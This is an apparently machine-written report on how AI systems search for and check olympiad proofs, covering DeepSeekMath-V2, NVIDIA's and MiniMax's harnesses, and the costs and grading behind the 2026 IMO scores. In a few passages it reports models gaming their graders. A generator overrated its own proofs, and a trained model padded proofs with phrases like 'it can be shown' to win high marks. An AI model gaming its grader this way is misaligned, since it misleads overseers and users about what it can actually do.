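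Proofs are harder to check because there is nothing to run. A proof-checking language such as Lean brings f practically to zero, but only for proofs written in that language. For proofs in ordinary prose, another model usually checks the argument, and developers have tried to lower f by training models specifically to do this.

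## DeepSeekMath-V2 and open models that check their own proofs

On 27 November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, the first open-weight model to reach a gold-medal score on IMO problems. It solved five of the six problems from 2025, as internal models at OpenAI and Google had done four months earlier. Anyone can download its 685 billion parameters under the Apache 2 licence, though the files take up 689 gigabytes (Willison, 2025). DeepSeek also published its training method and search procedure. Nearly all the computation in the search goes into checking proofs rather than writing them.

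### Why proofs are hard to select

GenCluster, the harness that won gold on the IOI problems, chose among programs by running them and grouping those with identical outputs. Neither step works for proofs in ordinary language. Proofs can't be run, so tests can't reject the wrong ones. They also can't be grouped for a vote, because two correct proofs may have hardly a sentence in common. Some olympiad problems ask for a number, but voting on the number can select a solution with a gap in its proof. A harness for proofs also gets only one submission per problem, while GenCluster had 50.

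Formal proofs, written in a language such as Lean, are the exception, because the harness can keep trying until one passes the computer's check. *h1* (2026) gives costs for this approach with models that anyone can buy. In one simple loop, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 problems from FATE-X, a set of formal theorem-proving problems, at $38 per problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 81 at $113 per problem. Successful attempts ran for up to 95 hours.

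Checking a proof written in prose requires another model to read it, and models without special training tend to mark too generously. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had experts mark 435 machine-written proofs from 0 to 7, then compared the experts' marks with those of several models. When o3 saw only the problem and the proof, its marks were off by 1.7 points on average and tended to be 0.9 too high. DeepSeek-R1's marks were off by 2.8 points and tended to be 2.6 too high.

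A lenient checker does the most damage on hard problems, where most candidate proofs are wrong. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, had GPT-5 judge 48 attempts at two hard problems from the 2025 USAMO, the US national olympiad. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Taking a majority of five judgements didn't help, and neither did supplying a reference solution. At that error rate, if 1% of candidates were correct, only about 6% of accepted proofs would be correct, even if the checker accepted every correct one.

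### Training a checker, and a checker of the checker

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, set out to train a better reader. They collected 17,503 problems from the Art of Problem Solving website and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Experts gave a sample of these proofs a mark of 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound overall but with small errors or omissions, and 0 if fatally flawed. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to train a model to list the faults in a proof and predict the expert's mark. If s is the expert's mark and s′ the predicted one, the reward was

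1 − |s′ − s|

This reward depends only on the mark, so a checker that gives a bad proof 0 for an invented reason gets the same reward as one that finds the real error. Invented faults would also mislead the later search, since the model uses the checker's criticisms to rewrite its proofs.

To close the loophole, DeepSeek trained a second checker, which it calls a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of earlier criticisms. It reads the problem, the proof and the first checker's criticism, and rates whether the faults exist and justify the mark. DeepSeek then multiplied the first checker's reward by this rating, so that a correct mark with an invented reason scored low. The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks stayed as accurate as before. But the second checker produced these quality figures, so they partly measure how well the first checker had learned to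 get high ratings from it.

The generator, the model that writes the proofs, learned from the checker's marks. At first it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the checker easily found faults in them. DeepSeek therefore made it follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the checker's mark for the proof, s′ is the mark the generator gives itself, and m is the second checker's rating of the self-assessment. The rewards below assume the best possible rating, m = 1.

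| Checker's mark | Generator's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

For any given proof, the model gets the highest reward when it assesses its work accurately. But the quality of the proof affects the reward more, since a half-right proof with an inflated self-assessment gets twice the reward of a worthless proof with an accurate self-assessment.

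As the generator improved, its errors became harder to spot, and the checker needed new examples to learn from. DeepSeek gradually automated the marking. It ran the checker many times on each new proof and had the second checker vote on whether each reported fault was real. If the second checker upheld enough of the reviews that gave the lowest mark, the proof received that mark. If it upheld no criticisms, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, no human marked any proofs. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic marks agreed well with experts' judgements, but give no figure.

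A model trained to check proofs may learn to judge style as well as mathematics. When Mahdavi and colleagues trained a smaller model to judge proofs, it became much better at matching human marks but hardly better at telling solutions with right final answers from those with wrong ones. They suspected that it had mostly learned to notice features such as missing justifications. They also showed that a rule based only on superficial features was right 65% of the time on one benchmark, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule accepted a proof only if it contained three hyphens in a row and its problem did not contain the word "triangle".

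### Up to half a million calls per problem

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used the finished model as both generator and checker:

1. The model writes 64 proofs and checks each of them 64 times.
2. The harness takes the 64 proofs with the highest average marks and pairs each with eight of its criticisms, preferring those that report a fault.
3. The model writes one new version of the proof for each pair. This adds 512 proofs to the pool.
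4. The harness repeats steps 2 and 3 for up to 16 rounds, and stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

Assuming that each new version also gets 64 checks, as the stopping rule implies, the maximum number of calls per problem is

- at the start: 64 + 64 × 64 = 4,160
- in each round: 512 + 512 × 64 = 33,280
- in total: 4,160 + 16 × 33,280 = 536,640

Only 8,256 of these calls generate proofs, and the other 98.5% check them. A problem needs just 4,160 calls if one of the first 64 proofs passes, while Problem 6, which the model failed to solve, probably ran to the limit. Shao and colleagues do not report token counts, costs, or how many rounds the solved problems took. If an average call used 10,000 tokens, a problem that ran to the limit would use about 5.4 billion, more than a third of what GenCluster used on the entire IOI. At an illustrative $0.40 per million tokens, that would cost about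 $2,100.

Running this many checks is useful because the harness stops at the first proof that passes them all. If the checker detects a certain kind of error in 10% of its readings, a proof with that error passes 64 independent checks with probability 0.9^64, or about 0.1%. Among 8,256 such proofs, about ten would pass. If the detection rate is 20%, the risk almost disappears. If the checker never detects the error, the proof will pass any number of checks.

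The rule can also reject correct proofs. A checker that wrongly finds fault with correct proofs in 5% of its readings would pass a correct proof on all 64 checks only 4% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate would do so 53% of the time. The search therefore needs a checker that rarely reports nonexistent faults, and DeepSeek trained the second checker to ensure this.

### What DeepSeek showed

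DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 35 of 42 on the 2025 IMO, with complete solutions to Problems 1 to 5. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six problems and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for North American undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. It solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems completely and the other with minor errors.

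The marks came from unnamed "mathematical experts", which is weaker support than Google had for its July result, marked by the IMO's own coordinators. All three contests were over before DeepSeek released the model, and Shao and colleagues describe no step to keep the contest problems out of the training data. The model may therefore have trained on the Putnam problems, which the students were seeing for the first time.

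DeepSeek also compared single attempts on 91 problems of its own, and its model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas. But DeepSeek's checker graded the proofs, and DeepSeek had trained its generator to score well with that checker, so the result is weak evidence of which model writes better proofs.

The 30 advanced problems that Google used to test its gold-medal model allow a better comparison. Human markers gave DeepSeekMath-V2 61.9% on them, compared with 65.7% for Google's internal model. Different people marked the two models, so the four-point gap may not reflect a real difference. Within four months, a downloadable model had still come close to an internal one on problems that the best public procedure of the summer could hardly solve.

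Shao and colleagues did not show how much the trained checker contributed. Measuring that would take a run with an ordinary model as the checker and the same number of calls. They also did not report how often a wrong proof passed all 64 checks.

### Marking proofs separately or comparing them

DeepSeek's harness marks each proof on its own. The alternative is to show a model several proofs together and ask which is best. Comparison can be easier than marking, but the number of model calls depends heavily on how the harness arranges the comparisons. A knockout tournament of n proofs needs n − 1 comparisons, because each one eliminates a proof, while comparing every pair needs n(n − 1)/2.

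| Method | 16 proofs | 64 proofs | 256 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark each proof once | 16 | 64 | 256 |
| Mark each proof 32 times | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| Knockout, two at a time | 15 | 63 | 255 |
| Compare every pair | 120 | 2,016 | 32,640 |
| GenSelect, up to 16 at a time | 1 | 5 | 17 |

The best published result for separate marking comes from Ma and colleagues' ProofGrader, which gives a strong model a reference solution and a marking scheme, and combines the marks from several runs. When ProofGrader chose one of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 out of 7. Choosing with a simple right-or-wrong judge gave an average of 2.48, and choosing by human experts' marks would have given 4.62. ProofGrader also did better than a knockout tournament. However, new problems have no reference solution, so it is more useful for marking benchmarks and training models than for choosing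 what to submit.

GenSelect, the selector that NVIDIA's team used in the AIMO competition, reduces the number of model calls by comparing up to 16 solutions at once. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) tested it in *GenSelect* on 256 contest problems with short answers, using 64 solutions per problem from the open-weight model QwQ-32B. Voting was right on 68.4% of the problems, separate marking on 69.1% and GenSelect on 72.1%, or 73.4% with eight repetitions. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, was 85.2%, so all three methods failed to select an available correct solution on more than a tenth of the problems. Comparing 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions at a time gave almost the same accuracy, so larger groups saved calls with little loss.

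Another experiment tested whether the calls used for selection would be better used to generate more solutions. With DeepSeek-R1, 32 solutions and a vote scored 84.4%, while 16 solutions and 16 runs of GenSelect scored 87.1%. With only four solutions and four selections, GenSelect had no advantage. These results may not carry over to proofs, because GenSelect works from short summaries of the solutions, which can leave out the step that fails.

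Mahdavi and colleagues compared the approaches on actual proofs. Neither marking each proof 32 times nor comparing every pair was consistently better across two models and two sets of problems, and reference solutions didn't improve the choice of proof. Earlier papers, including one by Ma and colleagues, had reached conflicting conclusions about which method was better. Small tests may be one reason. One of the two sets has only 29 problems, so a single problem changes the score by more than three percentage points.

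They propose combining the two methods. A knockout reduces 256 proofs to 16, and the model then marks each of the 16 proofs 32 times. This takes 240 + 512 = 752 calls, less than a tenth of the calls needed to mark all 256 proofs 32 times. On one problem from the 2025 USAMO, which gpt-oss-120b can barely solve, the combined method picked a correct proof half the time, while GenSelect alone never did. This result is weak evidence because it comes from a single problem.

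### Smaller models and shorter searches in 2026

DeepSeek soon applied the same approach to a general-purpose model. In December 2025 it reported that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 671 billion parameters, also scored 35 on the 2025 IMO, and 102 of 126 on that year's China Mathematical Olympiad. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model still used tokens much less efficiently than Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

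In March 2026 NVIDIA reported the same IMO score for Nemotron-Cascade 2, a far smaller model that uses three billion parameters for each token, compared with 37 billion for Speciale. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports training the model partly on about 800,000 examples of Speciale writing and checking proofs, so some of the small model's ability comes from the large one.

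Their search followed DeepSeek's procedure and used the same prompts, but it ran on NVIDIA's own software, with different settings from those in DeepSeek's paper. The model wrote 128 proofs, checked each 64 times, and rewrote the best 32 in up to eight rounds. If each of the 32 gets four new versions per round, the search makes at most 74,880 model calls per problem, about a seventh of DeepSeek's limit. Each call also takes much less computation because few of the model's parameters are active.

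The gold medal is less secure than the score suggests, because it depends on a mark given by a model. One of the paper's co-authors, who won gold at the 2015 IMO, marked five of the solutions. The solution to Problem 2 was a long calculation with coordinates, which Yang and colleagues thought hard for a person to verify, so they had a model mark it. It received full marks, without which the total would have been below the gold threshold. Model marks can be too generous. In their own tests on the 30 advanced problems, an automatic grader gave DeepSeekMath-V2 an average of 73.8%, 12 points more than the human markers did. They lowered this to 57.7% by giving a proof zero if any of 64 gradings gave it zero.

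SU-01, another small model, is the same size as Nemotron-Cascade 2 and gained much of its score from search. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) reports that it scored 21 on the 2025 IMO and 15 on the 2026 USAMO in single attempts, enough for bronze in both. With search, it scored 35 on each.

The Chinese company MiniMax needed far fewer calls. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts with 32 proofs from the company's M3 model and checks each four times, keeping the lowest mark. In each round, it selects four promising proofs that differ from one another. The model repairs the faults in each and writes a second version that takes a different route. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two proofs have perfect marks. It requires two because a single perfect mark could be a mistake. The top four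 proofs then enter a knockout in which three votes decide each match.

That is at most about 680 calls per problem, including a short summary of every proof, compared with more than 500,000 for DeepSeek. Chen and colleagues give no cost, but even if every call used the limit of 256,000 tokens, the total would be about 174 million per problem, close to what NVIDIA used on each problem at the 2026 IOI.

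With this search, M3's score on the 2025 IMO rose from 27 to 35, and its score on the 2026 USAMO from 26 to 36. Experts read the submitted proofs and agreed that every one with full marks was complete. On Problem 1 of the IMO, the best of the first 32 proofs was worth 1 point out of 7, and a complete one appeared only in the fourth round. On Problem 6, no proof earned a point in ten rounds.

Selection failed badly once, on Problem 2 of the USAMO, where the knockout chose a proof worth 2 points although the pool contained one worth 6. Choosing the best proof for every problem would have raised the total from 36 to 40.

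MiniMax could use so few checks partly because it had trained M3 to avoid proofs that only look right. When a single judge marked proofs during an earlier model's training, the share of highly marked proofs that an independent grader rated poor rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. Proofs became three times as long, and phrases like "it can be shown" replaced the hard steps. For M3, three judges marked each proof and the lowest mark counted. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's own account, adds that most of these judges were the latest frontier models from other developers, so M3's skill at proofs depends partly on those models.

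| System | Reported | Parameters | First proofs | Checks of each | Most rounds | IMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | November 2025 | 685 billion | 64 | 64 | 16 | 35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | December 2025 | 671 billion | – | – | – | 35 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | March 2026 | 30 billion | 128 | 64 | 8 | 35 |
| SU-01 | May 2026 | 30 billion | – | – | – | 35 |
| MiniMax-M3 with MaxProof | June 2026 | – | 32 | 4 | 10 | 35 |
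| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | – | 128 | 64 | 16 | 35 |

All six systems have the same score on the 2025 IMO, so it can no longer show which is best. The 2026 USAMO separates them a little. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports 41 of 42 for NVIDIA's largest model of the group, ahead of M3's 36 and SU-01's 35. The same model scored 82.3% on the 30 advanced problems, well above Google's internal model from the previous summer.

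The best closed models needed much less searching by then. On the full set of 60 problems, which includes the advanced 30, GPT-5.5 scored 90.9% in single attempts and M3 scored 67.4%, as graded by another OpenAI model. Even on the three more routine IMO problems, M3 needed seven to ten rounds to produce its winning proofs, which relied on exhaustive lists of cases. Chen and colleagues write that GPT-5.5 can already produce short, elegant proofs of such problems in one attempt.

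## The 2026 Mathematical Olympiad: perfect scores for tens of dollars and gold for 12 cents

In spring 2026, publicly available closed models were still well ahead of open-weight models at writing proofs. In MathArena's test on that year's USAMO, GPT-5.4 scored 95%, or about 40 of 42 points, and the best open-weight model scored about 45%, or 19 points. On the 2025 USAMO, Balunovic and colleagues, who run MathArena, had found no public model that reached 25%. Open-weight models could do much better with a long search, which brought MiniMax's M3, SU-01 and Nemotron 3 Ultra to between 35 and 41 points on the 2026 problems.

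At the IMO in July, two companies announced perfect scores for their own systems. Within days, an outsider reported perfect scores from three models that people could buy or download, at $20 to $51 for all six problems. Cline, a company that sells a coding tool, later reported a gold-medal score from a much cheaper open-weight model, in a run that cost 12 cents. The perfect scores are fairly well supported, but the 12-cent gold depends on how Cline counted attempts and marked the proofs.

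### Official entries

The students took the exam in Shanghai on 15 and 16 July. The medal boundaries were 29 points for gold, 23 for silver and 16 for bronze, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Gold required 35 points in 2025, so a system that scores 30 would earn gold by the 2026 boundary but not by the 2025 one. Only seven of the 666 contestants earned full marks, according to an Agence France-Presse story published by GMA News, *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*.

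One of the two perfect scores came from dots-note-3.0, a model from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, or RedNote in English. The company said it had submitted the proofs to the IMO's organisers for grading and that the rules prohibited human intervention. Companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and they had to answer within a time limit. Huawei announced the other perfect score, for its assistant Celia. It is less clear who marked Celia's proofs, because the statement about official grading came from RedNote.

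RedNote promised to release dots-note-3.0 "in the near future", according to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. It partly kept that promise on 14 August, when its laboratory, Dots studio, released dots3-note Preview, an open-weight model with 280 billion parameters. But van Weelie (2026) reports in *Dots studio releases dots3-note Preview* that the contest system used a separate branch of this model inside an internal harness. The harness generated proofs recursively and used tools to evaluate and improve them. People who download the Preview version therefore get a model related to the one used in the contest, but not the harness.

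Celia is also built on a downloadable model. Daily News' *Huawei's Xiaoyi AI Assistant Wins Gold at IMO 2026 with Perfect Score* describes it as an agent system built on Huawei's openPangu 2.0 Pro, which has 505 billion parameters. Neither company appears to have disclosed how many candidates or tokens its system used.

NVIDIA disclosed far more about an official entry that scored lower. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that IMO graders gave the entry 30 points, one above the gold cutoff. It solved every problem except 3 and 6, which earned it one point each. The system used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public release and two that NVIDIA had trained further on proofs. NVIDIA has since released those two, along with the training data, the harness and the submitted proofs.

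The harness follows the pattern of DeepSeekMath-V2 but makes fewer checks:

1. Each of the three versions writes 16 proofs from each of eight prompts, which suggest different approaches such as looking for counterexamples. That gives 384 proofs.
2. The two specially trained versions check every proof eight times each. The harness accepts a proof only if all 16 checks give it full marks.
3. If no proof passes, the harness takes up to 16 of the best proofs with their criticisms. Each version writes four revisions of each, for up to 192 new proofs. The search lasts at most eight rounds.
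4. If more than one version has produced an accepted proof, all three versions mark each finalist 16 times on the IMO's scale of 0 to 7. The harness submits the one with the highest average.

That comes to at most about 29,500 model calls per problem, roughly an eighteenth of DeepSeek's limit. Moshkov and colleagues split the first round among three versions because a second version solved problems the first could not, while doubling one version's attempts added little.

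The search produced all six submitted proofs within 100 minutes, after generating about 707 million tokens and using 1,464 processor-hours. Rounds already under way brought the totals to 2.31 billion tokens and 4,800 processor-hours, but the search found nothing better before the 4.5-hour deadline. At an illustrative $5 an hour for each NVIDIA GB200 processor, finding the proofs cost about $7,300 and the whole run cost about $24,000. The larger figure is fairer because nobody could know during the contest that the search had already produced its best proofs.

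NVIDIA let the search continue after the deadline. After another 610 million tokens and 890 processor-hours, it found a better solution to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians gave this solution 4 points out of 7, but they didn't have the official marking scheme, so the mark is only a rough guide. The solution to Problem 3 did not improve.

### Perfect scores from models that anyone can use

Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same six problems to four systems and wrote on LinkedIn that all four had scored 42. One came from the startup Axiom Math. Two were closed models that anyone can pay to use, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

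| Das's test | Score | Cost of all six problems | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | $20 | 3.8 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 42 | $31 | 17.4 hours |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42 | $51 | 2.5 hours |

These costs come to between $3.30 and $8.50 per problem. A year earlier, MathArena spent $54 on a GPT-5 run that earned 16 points. Kimi K3 cost less than Fable 5 but took almost twice the nine hours that students have, so it would have missed the deadline unless it worked on the problems in parallel.

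Das's scores are weaker evidence than marks from the IMO's coordinators. MathArena, whose human judges marked the 2025 proofs, does not appear to have published a test on the 2026 IMO.

The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026), which tested five models on the same problems, provides some independent support. AutoFyn is a harness for long tasks, and the report compares it with each provider's own coding agent. A proof earned 7 points only if it was complete, and 0 if any step it depended on was unproved. A frontier model that had not written the proof audited each run, and three past IMO medallists reviewed the audits.

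Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems in both AutoFyn and its provider's coding agent. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.0 points higher in AutoFyn than in OpenAI's agent. The maximum score is 42, so its average in OpenAI's agent was at most 40. A single run of Sol should therefore score close to perfect, but may still lose points.

### Cline's test

Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* looks for the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score. Cline gave each of eight models a problem and told it to submit its strongest complete solution. The models' only tool was one for submitting the answer, and Cline checked the run records for signs of web browsing.

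GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 marked each proof without being told which model had written it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. The graders had a marking scheme and reference solutions, including some in Lean. The table lists the results, including the number of problems on which each model earned all 7 points.

| Model | Score | Marks on Problems 1 to 6 | Problems with full marks | Stated price |
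|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 6 | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7 | 5 | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 7, 4, 7, 7, 7, 3 | 4 | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 7, 4, 3, 7, 7, 2 | 3 | $0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 7, 4, 2, 7, 7, 3 | 3 | $0.48 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 30 | 7, 2, 3, 7, 7, 4 | 3 | $1.07 |
| GLM 5.2 | 21 | 7, 0, 0, 7, 7, 0 | 3 | $2.39 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B A3B | 16 | 7, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1 | 1 | $0.23 |

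DeepSeek V4 Flash is an open-weight model that uses about 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. According to Cline, DeepSeek had not trained it specifically for olympiad problems. The model's stated price was about 1/140 of Fable 5's.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, was the cheapest way to get a perfect score. It cost less than Kimi K3 in both tests and scored at least as high. Kimi K3's advantage is that it is open-weight.

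### What the 12 cents leaves out

Cline ran every model several times and kept its best mark on each problem, but the stated price covers only the single best run. Cline disclosed both choices, but they mean that the 30 points and the 12 cents may not come from the same run.

Suppose one run earns 7, 4, 0, 7, 7 and 0, for a total of 25, and another earns 7, 0, 3, 7, 7 and 2, for a total of 26. Neither total reaches 29, but taking the best mark on each problem gives 7, 4, 3, 7, 7 and 2, for a total of 30. Cline reported those combined marks for V4 Flash, though the two runs here are invented.

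Taking the best mark on each problem can raise the score a lot, even with few attempts. Suppose a model always solves Problems 1, 4 and 5, and on each of the other three has a one-in-three chance of earning three points and otherwise earns none. A single run averages 24 points and reaches 30 only about 4% of the time, when the model earns three points on all three of those problems. With five attempts at each problem, the chance of earning the three points at least once is 1 − (2/3)^5, or about 87%. The chance of doing so on all three problems, for a reported score of 30, is about 65%.

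The graders compared every attempt with the marking scheme and reference solutions, and Cline then kept the best, so selection was free. A contestant, or a customer with a new problem, would have to pay for a selector, which might choose a worse proof.

Cline does not give the number of attempts, so the table below shows the full cost for assumed numbers, if every attempt at the six problems costs 12 cents like the priced run. The last column adds eight checks of each proof by a model, each at half the price of writing the proof, which makes the total five times as high.

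| Attempts at each problem | Writing the proofs | Writing and checking them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.12 | – |
| 5 | $0.61 | $3.00 |
| 10 | $1.20 | $6.10 |
| 30 | $3.60 | $18 |
| 100 | $12 | $61 |

V4 Flash remains cheap even when the cost includes every attempt. It could make 26 attempts at each problem for less than the stated price of GPT-5.6 Sol, but only five if the cost of checking is included, and Sol solved all six problems. The table may also be too optimistic, because failed attempts sometimes use more tokens than successful ones, and a cheap checker may not find the best proof.

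Sol's $3.23 and the other prices in Cline's table have the same problem. If every model had the same number of attempts at similar cost, counting them all would leave the 140 to 1 ratio between Fable 5 and V4 Flash unchanged, but Cline does not say whether the numbers were equal. Cline also used some of the runs to find and fix bugs in its harness, and did not include their cost.

In research mathematics, OpenAI reported that summer that an internal model had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. The main result on each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If the model had attempted 40 problems at $2,000 each and solved ten, each solution would have cost $8,000.

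### Nine points of partial credit

V4 Flash earned full marks on only three problems, which gave it 21 points, a bronze-medal score. Partial credit on Problems 2, 3 and 6 added nine points, for a total of 30. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro also scored 30, with full marks on the same three problems and nine points elsewhere. GLM 5.2 solved those three but earned nothing on the rest.

Students rarely collect so much partial credit. Three members of the UK team earned full marks only on Problems 1, 4 and 5, as V4 Flash did. Two of them finished with 22 points and a bronze medal, and the third with 26 and a silver. The British Mathematical Olympiad lists 18 scores for its six students on Problems 2, 3 and 6, and only one is between 2 and 6. In Cline's test, 13 of the 24 scores on those problems were in that range.

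Six students are a small sample, and a model may make real partial progress where a student would get stuck. Choosing the best of several attempts also makes partial credit more likely, because only one attempt has to earn it. But the marks could be too generous, and V4 Flash would have missed gold with two fewer points.

Before the marks came in, NVIDIA's own checker put its official entry at about 32 points. A separate panel of models graded the proofs afterwards and reached a similar total. The official graders gave 30. The whole difference was on Problems 3 and 6, where the models gave about four points in total and the official graders gave two. Moshkov and colleagues suspect that their model graders share a blind spot.

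If so, agreement between two model graders is not strong evidence that a mark is right. Cline's graders may have marked more accurately because they had reference solutions and a marking scheme, which NVIDIA's checker lacked during the contest. Still, five of V4 Flash's nine partial points were on Problems 3 and 6, where NVIDIA's graders had given too many points. An error of the same size would reduce V4 Flash's score to 28, a silver medal.

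NVIDIA's entry and V4 Flash have the same total score, but they differ much more in cost than in evidence of ability. NVIDIA solved one more problem, submitted a single proof for each problem, and had its work marked officially, at an illustrative cost of $24,000. One V4 Flash run costs about 12 cents, but that isn't yet a reliable estimate of the cost of an IMO gold medal.

### Why Kimi K3 scored both 42 and 35

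Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test but 35 in Cline's, where it lost three points on Problem 2 and four on Problem 6. Cline counted the model's best mark from several attempts, which should have raised its score above that of an ordinary run. Bad luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lower score, unless there were very few attempts.

The amount of computation is a more plausible explanation. Das's run with Kimi K3 cost $31, about six times the price Cline gives, and lasted more than 17 hours. A model with that much time can abandon a failed approach or repair a gap it would otherwise leave in its answer. The price ratio was about the same for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol scored 42 in both tests, so the cheaper run was already enough.

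The harness probably mattered too. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 also earned full marks on the 2026 IMO in a harness that had it solve, review and revise its work over several sessions. The study's open models mostly trailed GPT-5.6 Sol when they ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without this procedure. With the procedure, Kimi K3 nearly matched GPT-5.6 Sol across four science and programming olympiads. The study attributes the gains to review and revision, which turned failed attempts into accepted solutions.

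Other differences may account for some of the seven points. Cline warns that retries, small changes to the prompt and problems at the companies that host open-weight models can shift the scores. It also had to fix how its harness handled tool calls before getting its final results. The two tests had different graders, so the same proof of Problem 2 or Problem 6 might have received different marks.

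The *AutoFyn Technical Report* provides the clearest measurement of what a harness can add, because it tested the same model, GLM 5.2, in different harnesses. GLM 5.2 averaged 20.7 points in its provider's coding agent, close to the 21 it earned with Cline, and 32.0 in AutoFyn. By the official boundaries, the lower average would earn a bronze medal and the higher one a gold. The report's marking was strict and gave no points for an unfinished argument. AutoFyn's developers wrote the report and had an interest in showing a large gain, but the medallists' review of the audits offers some protection against bias.

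Better software did not help the weaker models in the AutoFyn test solve Problem 3. They failed in all 18 runs, some in AutoFyn and some in their providers' agents. Kimi K3 earned full marks on it even in Cline's cheaper test. Someone using one of the weaker models would probably get more for their money by switching to Kimi K3 than by paying for more attempts.

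## How far public models are behind

Public models matched the contest systems much sooner in 2026 than in 2025. An open-weight model reached OpenAI's gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO about four months after OpenAI announced it. Models that anyone could use matched the perfect scores at the 2026 IMO within days. On broader tests, most estimates still put open-weight models three to eight months behind the best closed models on sale. Open-weight models are further behind the laboratories' unreleased models.

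### The contests by date

OpenAI announced its IMO score on 19 July 2025, and DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2 on 27 November. Adding up the days in each month gives the lag:

12 (July) + 31 (August) + 30 (September) + 31 (October) + 27 (November) = 131 days

The other contests allow similar comparisons, though some have only approximate dates.

| Result | Internal system | Closed model on sale | Open-weight model |
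|---|---|---|---|
| AIMO problems, 43 to 47 of 50 | March 2025 (o3-preview) | No test on the same problems | 38 of 50 by 1 December 2025, on harder problems |
| IMO 2025, 35 of 42 | 19 July 2025 | Late July 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, unknown number of runs) | 27 November 2025 |
| IOI 2025, gold | August 2025 (533 points) | By October 2026 (full marks on Vals AI's test) | October 2025 (447 points) |
| ICPC 2025, 12 of 12 | September 2025 | Same contest (GPT-5, 11 of 12) | No match known (a small NVIDIA model averaged 9.4 in 2026) |
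| AtCoder final 2026, first place | July 2026 | Days later (a comparable model, without the contest harness) | No match known |
| IMO 2026, 42 of 42 | July 2026 | July 2026 (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5) | July 2026 (Kimi K3) |

AlphaCode is missing because no later public model appears to have a comparable score on the contests it entered in simulation.

Most of the later models had easier conditions or scored lower. DeepSeekMath-V2 matched OpenAI's 35 points, but the problems had been online for four months, and the experts who graded its proofs were unnamed. At the IOI, the open-weight run finished 87 points below OpenAI's system. Gemini 2.5 Pro's five IMO proofs had no named outside graders.

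The 2026 IMO gives the best protection against contamination because Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, the second day of the exam, and had practically no chance to train it on the problems. The launch date comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Moonshot scheduled the release of the parameters, which people need to run the model themselves, for 27 July, 11 days after paying customers got access. The perfect score is less certain, since Kimi K3 earned only 35 points in Cline's test.

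The date of a result can also be much later than the date of the model behind it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, dates gpt-oss-120b to 5 August 2025, within days of that year's IOI. NVIDIA's researchers reported a gold-medal score with it in October. Anyone could have downloaded the model in the meantime, but nobody had published a harness that got such a score out of it, so most of the lag in this case was the time it took to develop the harness.

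For o3, by contrast, the release date understates the lag. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. The released model was weaker than the announced one, o3-preview, so customers still had to wait for a model that matched o3-preview.

### Lags on broader tests

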